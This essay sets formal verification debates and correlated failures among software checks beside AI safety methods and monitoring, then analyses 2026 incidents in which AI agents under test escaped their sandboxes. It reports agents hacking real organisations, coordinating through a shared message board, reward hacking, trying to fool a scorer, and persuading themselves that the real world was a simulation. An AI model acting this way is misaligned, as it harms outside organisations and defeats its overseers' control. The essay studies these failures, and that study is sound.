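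On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the station was new, relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. When staff first recognised the problem, they tried to override the system but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

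Smith argued that even a complete proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. He set aside the difficulty of producing such a proof. In 1985 researchers could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, and SDI would need at least ten million.

His reason was that programmers always work from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world their program deals with. Traffic lights, for example, may detect waiting cars by the metal in them. A bicycle contains too little iron to set off the detector, so the cyclist waits at a red light that never changes. Programmers write the specification, and then the program, in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. At Thule, a proof would have shown that the program met its specification, even though both left out the moon.

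Smith called this "relative consistency" and thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call it correctness. Logicians had a precise theory of how a description relates to a model, but nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world. Simulation could not test the model against the world, because programmers build a simulation from the same model. Only real-world use could, and Smith hoped that SDI would never be tested that way.

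He also showed how a specification can fail even for simple arithmetic. Suppose a programmer wants to split a number into two factors and specifies that the program must return two numbers whose product is the original. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer forbids the number 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Both versions satisfy their specifications, so both could be proved correct. Russell and colleagues later illustrated the same failure of validation with a vacuum cleaner.

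Smith saw some value in proofs, because programmers have to state their model in full to write one and often find mistakes as they do so. He also applied his argument to people, who reason from partial models too. A person with only a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe would worry him as much as a computer would. He suggested that governments use treaty negotiations to slow the weapons down.

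He ended by predicting that there would always be another moonrise. The article *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* applied the argument to expert systems and concluded that they could never make infallible decisions.

### Fetzer and his opponents

Three years later James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, made a more sweeping claim. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which has physical effects when it runs. A mathematician can prove that a method of adding two numbers always gives the right sum, but a computer with a failing chip may get the sum wrong, and no proof about the method can rule that out. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

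Fetzer described a gap between a program and the machine that runs it, while Smith described one between the model and the world outside. Because of the second gap, the computer at Thule could have run its program perfectly and still reported the moon as missiles.

Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, the editor of the RISKS digest, replied to Fetzer's article in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published it. *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that he had cited no researcher who claimed to offer an absolute guarantee, and that many technical papers had carefully explained what proofs could not do. Fetzer answered that well-known writers on verification had made the claim. He did not think the method useless, but he thought nobody should pursue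 it believing it could guarantee how a program would behave.

The editor, Peter Denning, defended his decision to publish after reports from four reviewers and four rounds of revision. He announced that John Rushby would organise a special section on program verification. In 2025, Rushby and Robin Bloomfield examined AI safety frameworks and found no hazard analysis in them.

In their letter, Leveson and Neumann welcomed serious discussion of the limits of verification, but objected that Fetzer had attacked a promise that people who practised verification did not make. They were not disputing what Smith had said. Peter Ladkin, the system safety specialist, answered Smith directly in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He agreed that a proof doesn't guarantee that a program will do what people intended, and added that almost everyone in software engineering already accepted this, including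 the people who worked on proofs.

Ladkin thought Smith was wrong to treat every model as a distortion. Somebody who counts five oranges in a bowl has ignored their colour and taste, but there really are five. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel, by contrast, is a separate object that resembles the real one only in some ways. A proof about an arithmetic chip is therefore much more reliable than a proof about a machine that gives drugs to a patient, whose body the programmers can only approximate. Ladkin wanted to know which requirements engineers could prove. He thought they could state a rigorous requirement even for a system with a human operator, such as "if the pilot follows the manual, the aircraft will stay within its limits", but nobody can prove that the pilot will follow the manual.

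Ladkin was less patient with Fetzer. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) pointed out that a specification can be logically equivalent to "true", in which case the proof that a program meets it takes one step. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to rely on the program, since every program satisfies a specification that requires nothing.

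Smith's and Fetzer's papers were not hard to find together. According to the bibliography *Philosophy of Computer Science*, a 1993 collection on program verification included both.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) to make proof central to AI safety. They argued that tests alone could not justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compared AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade only after they understood the theory better.

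Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a calculated limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model would relate a molecule's structure to the diseases it could cause. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help somebody make a pathogen or a poison, and to accept useful ones. The verifier would check the system's decisions against both, so nobody would have to understand how the system reached them. This avoids part of Byrnes's difficulty, that engineers can't vouch for a machine they don't understand,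 but people would instead have to understand biology well enough to trust the world model's predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues graded each part by how much safety it would provide. A world model might be a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read or, two levels up, a set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked. Near the top are models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Verifiers range from no guarantee at all, through ordinary testing, to a proof short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of these eleven levels would give the strong guarantees the researchers wanted.

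As Dalrymple and colleagues define it, a guarantee always holds "with respect to the world model". Smith had said the same of every proof of correctness, but he offered it as a reason for distrust. Dalrymple and colleagues instead made the model a separate component that outsiders could inspect, argue about and improve.

### Errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world may be too complicated for anybody to model accurately enough. Their main reply was that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They gave a simple formula. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and somebody has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then people should believe that it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

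(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a thousand. The probability is about 99 per cent over 10 steps, about 90 per cent over 100 steps, and 37 per cent over 1,000 steps. To keep it at 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps, the model could make at most about one error in a million steps.

The formula improves on Smith, who said only that models fail, not how much any particular failure should reduce a person's confidence. But someone still has to supply ε, which describes how the model relates to the world, and Smith said there was no theory of that relation. In September 1960 the radar at Thule was new, and the engineers there had not thought of the moon. If asked for ε then, they would probably have given a very small number.

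Past experience doesn't always supply ε either. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that a self-driving car may drive a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers have got used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

They had two more replies. One was that the worst AI disasters people imagine involve a system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough for people to model well. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI agent could correct its plan as it went along, without ever having a model accurate enough to support a proof. A traveller with a poor map can likewise cross a country by taking another road when one is closed. The agent would also need only one plan that worked, while the verifier would have to cover every plan it might try.

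The other reply was that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Smith had credited proofs with the same benefit.

The proposal improves most on the older discussion in its treatment of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of people could be both accurate and understandable. They suggested that the world model instead list a range of things each person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. Ladkin's requirement protected the aircraft only if the pilot followed the manual. A requirement of the newer kind could also cover a pilot who ignored the manual, if somebody had listed that mistake. The list might well have omitted an operator mounting a training tape on the wrong drive, as one did in the American warning system.

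Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted engineers to monitor the system in use for signs that the world model was wrong. If any appeared, a trustworthy backup would take over and bring the system to a safe state. The backup matters because engineers can't safely switch off the controller of a car in traffic. Engineers could also approve a system for a limited period, after which it would shut down unless somebody verified it again.

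Smith had discussed this kind of correction too. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel and misses can use its cameras to find out that its model was wrong, provided it has suitable sensors and can recover from the mistake. A missile-warning system whose first serious mistake starts a war can't learn from it. Monitoring will therefore help most with cars, laboratories and factories, where a system can stop safely, and least with the disasters that Byrnes worried about, where there is no second attempt.

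The main text of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites neither Smith nor Fetzer, but it refers to Khlaaf several times and cites Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, with two other books, as an overview of safety engineering. It also mentions much older work. It lists Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863, among the people who had warned about intelligent machines, and credits a 1961 program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as arguably the first to have the paper's three components.

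Leaving Smith out probably didn't delay them much. Russell and Tegmark had already made his main point in their 2015 priorities article, and anyone trained in verification would have known it. The 2024 paper went further than Smith by proposing ways to measure the error, watch for it and recover from it.

Knowing about the older dispute might still have helped them choose a name. Smith had wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" because people would hear it as a promise of more than any proof could show. Fetzer then attacked that promise, and ten specialists protested that they had never made it. "Guaranteed safe AI" is open to the same misunderstanding, since a reader who sees only the title won't know that the guarantee depends on a model.

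### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers who can't make one safeguard perfect often add others. In the 1970s computer scientists began to apply this idea to software. Several programmers would each write a program from the same specification, and the computer would run all the versions and take a vote, so that the others could outvote a mistake in one. The calculation that made the method attractive depended on the versions failing independently.

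John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested this assumption in a 1986 paper. Students at the two universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide from radar readings whether an imaginary missile defence should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

Most of the programs were very reliable. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and as many as eight failed together on a few. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never met made mistakes in the same places.

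The experiment, which used students and a fairly small program, showed that nobody can calculate the value of extra versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates. It did not show that extra versions are worthless.

An AI company faces the same calculation when it puts several checks on an AI system. Suppose three monitors each miss 1 harmful action in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same action with a probability of:

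0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is 1 in a million. Now suppose that all three monitors miss 1 particular harmful action in 1,000, perhaps because it is spread over many harmless-looking steps. Each monitor still misses 1 in 100 overall, so testing them one at a time would give the same results as before. But together they now miss at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times as many. Only a tenth of each monitor's mistakes are shared, but those shared mistakes remove nearly all the benefit of having three monitors. A fourth monitor with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

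These figures apply to harmful actions that turn up by chance. An AI agent or a criminal trying to get past the monitors would look for the kind of action that defeats all three, and could then use it every time. The shared weakness would then matter much more than its frequency in ordinary cases suggests.

Dalrymple and colleagues mentioned the same method in their discussion of testing. They wrote that if two components each fail no more than once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both will fail together no more than once in n² cases. Their examples were a car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lasers, and a group of different AI models that look for malicious requests. They stated the independence condition correctly, but didn't discuss in that passage how often it is met.

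### Whether alignment methods fail together

Dung and Mai (2025) took up that question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for the methods developers use, or hope to use, to train safe AI. They noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both adopted "defence in depth", which means combining several protections in case some fail.

They began with an example like Knight and Leveson's. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If their failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

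Dung and Mai chose seven methods and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three fit easily into the way companies now train language models. In these, the model learns from people's ratings of its answers, from another AI's ratings based on written principles, or from a supervisor less capable than itself. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds the signals inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them. Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and trains the next AI on the results. The last method, Scientist AI, would be a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

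The seven conditions describe general ways such methods might fail. A method may cost so much that companies won't use it, or stop working when AI improves suddenly or very far. A model may learn early in its training to pretend that it shares its makers' goals. Several AIs may work together against their supervisors. Training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure programs, may make it behave badly in general. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. A model may take the wrong lesson from its safety training and act on it in new situations.

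| Method | Conditions that could defeat it, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people | 5 | 0 |
| Ratings by another AI | 6 | 0 |
| Training by a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 |

The overlap matters more than the counts. According to Dung and Mai, the same six conditions could defeat both ratings by another AI and training by a weaker supervisor, so a company that used both would still be exposed to all six. They explained that the cheap methods share weaknesses because they rely on the same training process. Debate and representation engineering fit together much better, since the only condition that clearly threatens both is that the AI learns the wrong lesson from safety training. Nobody yet knows whether the two would work together in practice.

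Scientist AI and iterated amplification look best in the table, but both are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubted that private companies would pay for them. They also contradicted themselves on iterated amplification, marking it in the table as not prone to deception or collusion but writing in their explanation that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai described their whole analysis as exploratory. A yes-or-no table also can't show how often two methods would fail on the same occasion. Both might be open to deception, for example, and still catch different deceptive models. Knight and Leveson had counted joint failures, while Dung and Mai reasoned about what might cause them.

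Dung and Mai wrote that, as far as they knew, the question of which AI safety techniques share failure modes had not received "any dedicated treatment before". They may well be right about AI safety techniques, but they cited neither Knight nor Leveson, whose 1986 experiment had treated the same question about programs nearly forty years earlier. They did cite work from safety science, including James Reason's comparison of protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. Engineers can learn from Reason's comparison to worry about the holes, and from the 1986 experiment how to find out whether the holes line up more often than they would by chance.

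This repetition probably did some harm. Dung and Mai ended by asking for experiments on shared failures, and Knight and Leveson's experiment already provides a design for one. A company could plant harmful actions in some of a million records of AI behaviour, give all the records to three monitors, and count how many of the harmful actions all three missed. It could then compare that count with the number expected if the monitors failed independently. Companies can already do this with monitors and with the training methods they use now, but not with iterated amplification, which, as far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had used to train a leading AI system.

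AI researchers could also have learned from the 1986 result not to expect much from having different people build each system. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made mistakes on the same inputs. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may have more in common than the students' programs did.

Dung and Mai also argued that a less reliable method can be more worth studying than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons. Suppose a company's existing checks all miss the same 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. A new check that misses only those actions would be extremely accurate, but it wouldn't catch anything the others miss. A check that misses 1 in 10 harmful actions, for unrelated reasons, would cut the share that gets past every check to 1 in 10,000.

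Neither paper's lesson has spread widely. In February 2026, months after Dung and Mai's analysis, the reader who answered Byrnes on LessWrong still multiplied the failure rates of three AI checkers as if the checkers would fail independently.

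## Whether the fault lies in the model or its surroundings: the incidents of 2026

Engineers and alignment researchers had mostly argued about machines that did not exist yet, or about programs such as the Dutch benefits system that could not try to circumvent anyone. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations' computers. The companies running the tests published long accounts, so engineers and alignment researchers can each explain the same events in their own way.

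### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the protections it gives customers, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, and relied on sealed test computers to contain them.

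METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two researchers to investigate the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of safety cases. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents left one another messages in a software store they all used. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 agents joined the attack.

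Anthropic's incidents were smaller. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that ran some of its tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test computers were online. The models treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise.

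### A safety engineer's reading

In Leveson's terms, the loss is harm to an outside organisation, and the hazard is that an agent skilled at hacking, with its protections off, can reach a computer outside the test. Anyone could have written both down before the first run, without a theory of the agent's goals.

A safety engineer would then look at what was supposed to prevent it. OpenAI had sealed each test computer separately, but they all fetched software from the same store, and many used the same credential. The store therefore undermined the separation between agents and the separation between the agents and the internet. At Anthropic, nobody had checked that the internet connection was off.

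Both companies also discovered the problem late. OpenAI's agents had started leaving notes in the store in May, when one asked any others to upload a file it was missing. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test didn't have to stop. By 4 July the agents were so busy that the store crashed, and security staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

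Dobbe's conditions for a working controller help to locate the failure. OpenAI's staff wanted to contain the agents, had the power to stop the test and received an accurate alarm two weeks before the attack, but they lacked an accurate idea of what the agents might do next. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders didn't know at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

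Hugging Face noticed the intruders first and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after agents had attacked its internal systems and set off another alarm.

Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April. The company found all three within a day of starting its review in July, so evidence of the first had been in its records for about three months without anybody looking for it. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance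 of seeing even one.

There is less evidence about organisational pressure. The security research firm IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Restarting the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store looks like the kind of hurry that Kroll and colleagues described. But OpenAI said it was still examining the practices behind its response, and METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. Nobody outside the company yet knows whether a deadline influenced the decision.

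### An alignment researcher's reading

The engineer's account explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. OpenAI had given them a software puzzle whose instructions allowed only one way of solving it.

Many of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the named flaw could not produce the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

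Reward hacking followed, the same fault that had kept OpenAI's boat circling in its lagoon ten years earlier. The company reviewed the research model's training and found many cases. One agent had to recreate a hidden program but found a way to copy it instead, and the training rewarded the copy. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site had no setting for the time, so the agent took control of the computer to change the time and was also rewarded. Such behaviour became more common as training went on.

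METR read the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, and found that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

None of this requires malice, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yudkowsky had not expected hostility either, and his example of the machine that makes people smile fits what happened after OpenAI repaired the store. The engineers had closed the routes they knew about, but within two days agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

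Unlike Yudkowsky's score-maximising robot, though, some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. They ended their runs early, or risked breaking their own test, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. METR thinks this may come from OpenAI training agents to collaborate, but it didn't investigate.

The agents were also wrong about the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. But OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags, without leaving the test. A model that cared only about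 its score would have had no reason to attack anyone if it had known how OpenAI was marking it.

OpenAI gives a slightly different motive, saying the agents were looking for answers online. METR's account rests on more detailed evidence. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding answers, so at least 86 showed an interest in both. But an AI program classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully.

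### Changing the model or changing the setting

If the fault lay in the surroundings, different models in the same position should behave alike. Anthropic's incidents offer a rough test, since three models reached the internet through the same kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into one company, worked out that its target was real, and stopped.

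Anthropic warned that three incidents in different scenarios don't amount to an experiment. They do show that a bad setting doesn't fully determine what a model will do. In August the British AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a faulty connection was not to blame.

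If the fault lay in the model, however, changing the surroundings should make little difference. OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and software its models run with when customers use them. In preliminary results, the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computers outside the task. That is a large effect from surroundings alone, although OpenAI devised the test itself, after the event. Even that reduction might not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents at once. A hundredfold cut in the 700 attackers would have left seven, and only one agent was needed to find the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face.

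The two explanations also overlap, because a model's training is part of its surroundings. The research model had trained on tasks during the weeks when the store was insecure and agents were already using it to pass messages. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to agents during the test. A mistake by the people who ran the computers in May had become a tendency of the model by July, and rebuilding the store erased the messages but could not remove that tendency.

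OpenAI's report has separate lessons for security and for alignment, and CyberScoop summed up its conclusion as a failure of both. In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its task. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This later admission carries more weight, because a company that sells models has an interest in blaming the harness.

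### What each side had been missing

An engineer who found a broken question in an ordinary test would expect it to waste a run. To recognise it as a hazard, she would have to know that the system had learned to persist and that its training had rewarded it for getting round obstacles. Kroll and colleagues set aside questions of risk "from AI", so they would have had no particular reason to ask about that. Leveson's method can account for it, since an analyst can include what a controller has learned among the reasons for an unsafe action, but the analyst would need an alignment researcher to tell her what to look for.

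Alignment researchers knew about reward hacking long before the attack, but that knowledge didn't help prevent it. Some people at OpenAI saw the message board in May and others saw it in June, but no rule required anyone to report unauthorized communication between agents as an incident. Safety engineers, who have studied this problem for decades, treat a near miss as evidence, record it, and make sure it reaches someone who can stop the work. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for a similar approach, in which AI companies would log such incidents systematically and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

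AI safety researchers had also come to think of tests more as a way to find dangers than as dangerous themselves. They had a good reason to run a test with the protections off, but its safety then depended on its container, much as the Therac-25's safety depended on its software once the manufacturer had removed the protective hardware. Anthropic now says that companies must hold test environments to the same security standard as any other system their models run in.

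### What the companies changed

Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. These pauses were closer to an airline grounding its aircraft until engineers fix a fault than to the pause some people in AI safety have long wanted, which is meant to keep AI from becoming more powerful too quickly.

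OpenAI's new barriers follow the engineers' principle that no single part should be able to cause an accident. Two separate sets of network controls now surround risky work, so an agent that defeats one still faces the other. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services like the software store. Anthropic introduced rules for outside testers and, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Many of these measures came from computer security, a profession that took no part in the old argument. The older engineering ideas may be reaching AI companies more through their security staff than through Leveson's work.

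The alignment researchers' contribution is clearest in training. OpenAI plans to use additional reward models, programs that score a model's behaviour during training, to discourage cheating and unsafe actions. Faulty rewards taught the agents some of these habits, so this addresses a cause that stronger barriers would not. OpenAI will also set thresholds at which staff must step in.

Two of the changes combine both approaches. OpenAI is extending a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of deception or escape, an idea from AI safety, and has added an alarm procedure like a power station's. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The method depends on models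 continuing to write down what they are doing, as they did quite openly in July. Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or looks for a solution elsewhere. Engineers have long tested machines by breaking something on purpose, but the purpose here is to learn how the model behaves.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, and Anthropic said it planned a METR review too. These investigations resemble the ones that follow an air crash, but the investigators had much less freedom. The three who went to OpenAI had six days there, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They could not assess how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the company's remedies would work. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from their report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions had been removed without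 explanation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that a checker similar to what it checks may share its blind spots. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that it once left out that an agent's behaviour had been plainly deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.
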